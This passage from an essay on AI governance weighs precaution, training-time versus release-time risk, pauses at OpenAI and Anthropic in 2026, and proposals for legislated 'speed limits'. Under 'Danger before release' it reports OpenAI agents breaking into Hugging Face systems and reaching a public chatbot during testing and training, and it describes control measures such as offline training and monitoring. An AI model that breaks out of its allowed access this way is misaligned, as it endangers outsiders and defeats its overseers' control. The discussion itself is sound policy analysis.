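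If they are right, a government cannot defend inaction by saying that nobody knows how likely the catastrophe is. That argument rules out inaction without ranking the other options, so it doesn't tell the government which measures to take. If one country banned AI development on its own, the work might move to places with weaker rules, and both supporters and opponents of the ban could then appeal to precaution. But a government can restrain every developer within its borders at once, so it has less excuse than a single company for saying that somebody else would go ahead.

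### Danger before release

A rule about releasing models does little to prevent harm that happens before release. In July 2026, during testing, an autonomous OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In another incident, an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report. Neither incident was a catastrophe, but both put outsiders at risk while the company was still testing or training a model.

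According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now conducts frontier training without live internet access because it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment at that stage. It also monitors all internal uses in which models have access to tools. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's employees, and another before outsiders can use it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

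Training and deployment need separate judgements because their alternatives differ. A company that is about to train a model can train it in a sealed network, train a weaker one or wait. Once the model exists, the company can also keep it in-house, give it only to selected users or delete it. The people at risk gain little from a model during training, since it can't yet cure disease, for example. To justify the danger, the company has to point to later benefits, which depend on the model turning out safe enough to use.

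Arguments from marginal risk are weaker during training. If a rival has already released a model that helps criminals, releasing another may make little difference to them. But the rival's release doesn't reduce the harm that a company's own model could do if it escaped.

In 2025, OpenAI said it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model. On September 1, 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards and planned to release the model.

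This was compatible with the rule, which forbids continuing without adequate safeguards but lets OpenAI decide what is adequate. The company had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, and by August 2026, with Astra close to that threshold, it was rewriting the framework. Learning more over a year is a good reason to revise a rule, but a limit protects people less if the people it binds revise it as they approach it. The doctors at Trinity may have done this when they described their safe dose as "raised".

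### Two pauses

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety. It also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI says it takes such steps when it needs more time to meet its own safety standards. It also says it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It has introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose.

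A requirement to produce a safety case before continuing sets a limit on danger. The developer has to show that the danger is low enough, and showing that a competitor's model is worse does not suffice. OpenAI said that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Its pause is evidence against the idea that no company can stop alone, although pausing for weeks is much easier than pausing for years.

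On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes him as saying that no incident, or credible fear of one, had caused the delay. According to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026), more than a hundred employees were to move to safety work, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial".

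Here the company was choosing between training the model in November and training it in January with better protection, and it thought the improvement justified the delay. The leaders of the Trinity test reasoned the same way when they waited for the storm to pass. One can judge January better without believing that training in November would have exceeded a limit. But Amodei added that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, which does set a standard for the model to meet.

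Anthropic's shares rose by more than 8% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company first sold shares to the public. Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise does not prove that caution costs a company little money, but it suggests that investors didn't regard a short delay as a disaster.

### Changing the alternatives

A company that continues because others would continue could also try to change what the others do. If one of the five developers in the invented case stops alone, the risk falls from 15% to 14%, or by less if the other four take over its staff and customers. If all five stop, the risk falls to 10%. A developer might reasonably refuse to give up its business to reduce the risk by one percentage point, but agree to do so if the others did too and the risk fell by five points.

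Amodei proposed coordinated slowing in an essay in September 2026, and restated the plan in November. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its three steps are independent evaluators with the same access as employees, cooperation between democratic governments and industry on the pace of AI, and coordination with China on safety, combined with export controls. He now also wanted American legislation based on five principles:

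1. Companies would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the most advanced models.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. A new model could not help to build its successors for 60 to 90 days.
5. The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

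The fifth principle is close to Anthropic's original promise, except that it would apply to every American developer. Anyone who thought the promise failed only because it bound a single company should welcome the change. The fourth is a speed limit, which Amodei compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor (quoted in Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). Anthropic plans to test a waiting period of only 14 days on its own (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). The gap between 14 days and 60 suggests how much further the company would go if its competitors had to do the same.

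Amodei also argued that one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. This is a good argument for legislation, and Anthropic itself had made such a retreat nine months earlier.

OpenAI published a proposal within hours of Amodei's essay. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. They also called for developers to prove that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each new threshold. They argued that common standards would keep careful companies from being at a competitive disadvantage. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports the company's view that it would be better to give up superintelligence than to risk losing control of humanity's future.

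Taken literally, that sentence rules out any risk of losing control, whatever the benefits, much as Compton's remark about Nazi slavery ruled out any risk of ending the world. The proposal itself is less strict, because its limits would rise as people became more confident in the safeguards. It does not specify who would enforce the limits. OpenAI favours measuring how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist has acknowledged that this measure is hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot check the figures OpenAI has published.

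Others want a limit that doesn't rise. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The article also reports that safety experts doubt Amodei's plan would stop the most dangerous advances. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that his proposals had met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

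Amodei rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He also objects to treating AI as a throw of the dice with fixed odds, because the risk depends on how people build it. He is right that the policy to judge is a particular way of building AI, and that a careful approach might be acceptable even if a careless one isn't. But a careful approach still carries some risk, and someone has to judge whether it is low enough. Amodei accepts this in a parenthesis, saying that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, and he doesn't make that promise depend on what anyone else would do.

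Amodei's main reason against stopping is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. President Trump has cited the danger of China catching up to argue for lighter rules, while Amodei concludes that America should regulate its own companies and block the export of chips and chip-making equipment to China. If the export controls work, they lengthen the American lead, which gives careful companies more time. But they would not make Chinese developers more careful. For that, Amodei has to rely on the agreement with China that he also wants, and on Chinese leaders' willingness to make one with a country that is trying to hold them back.
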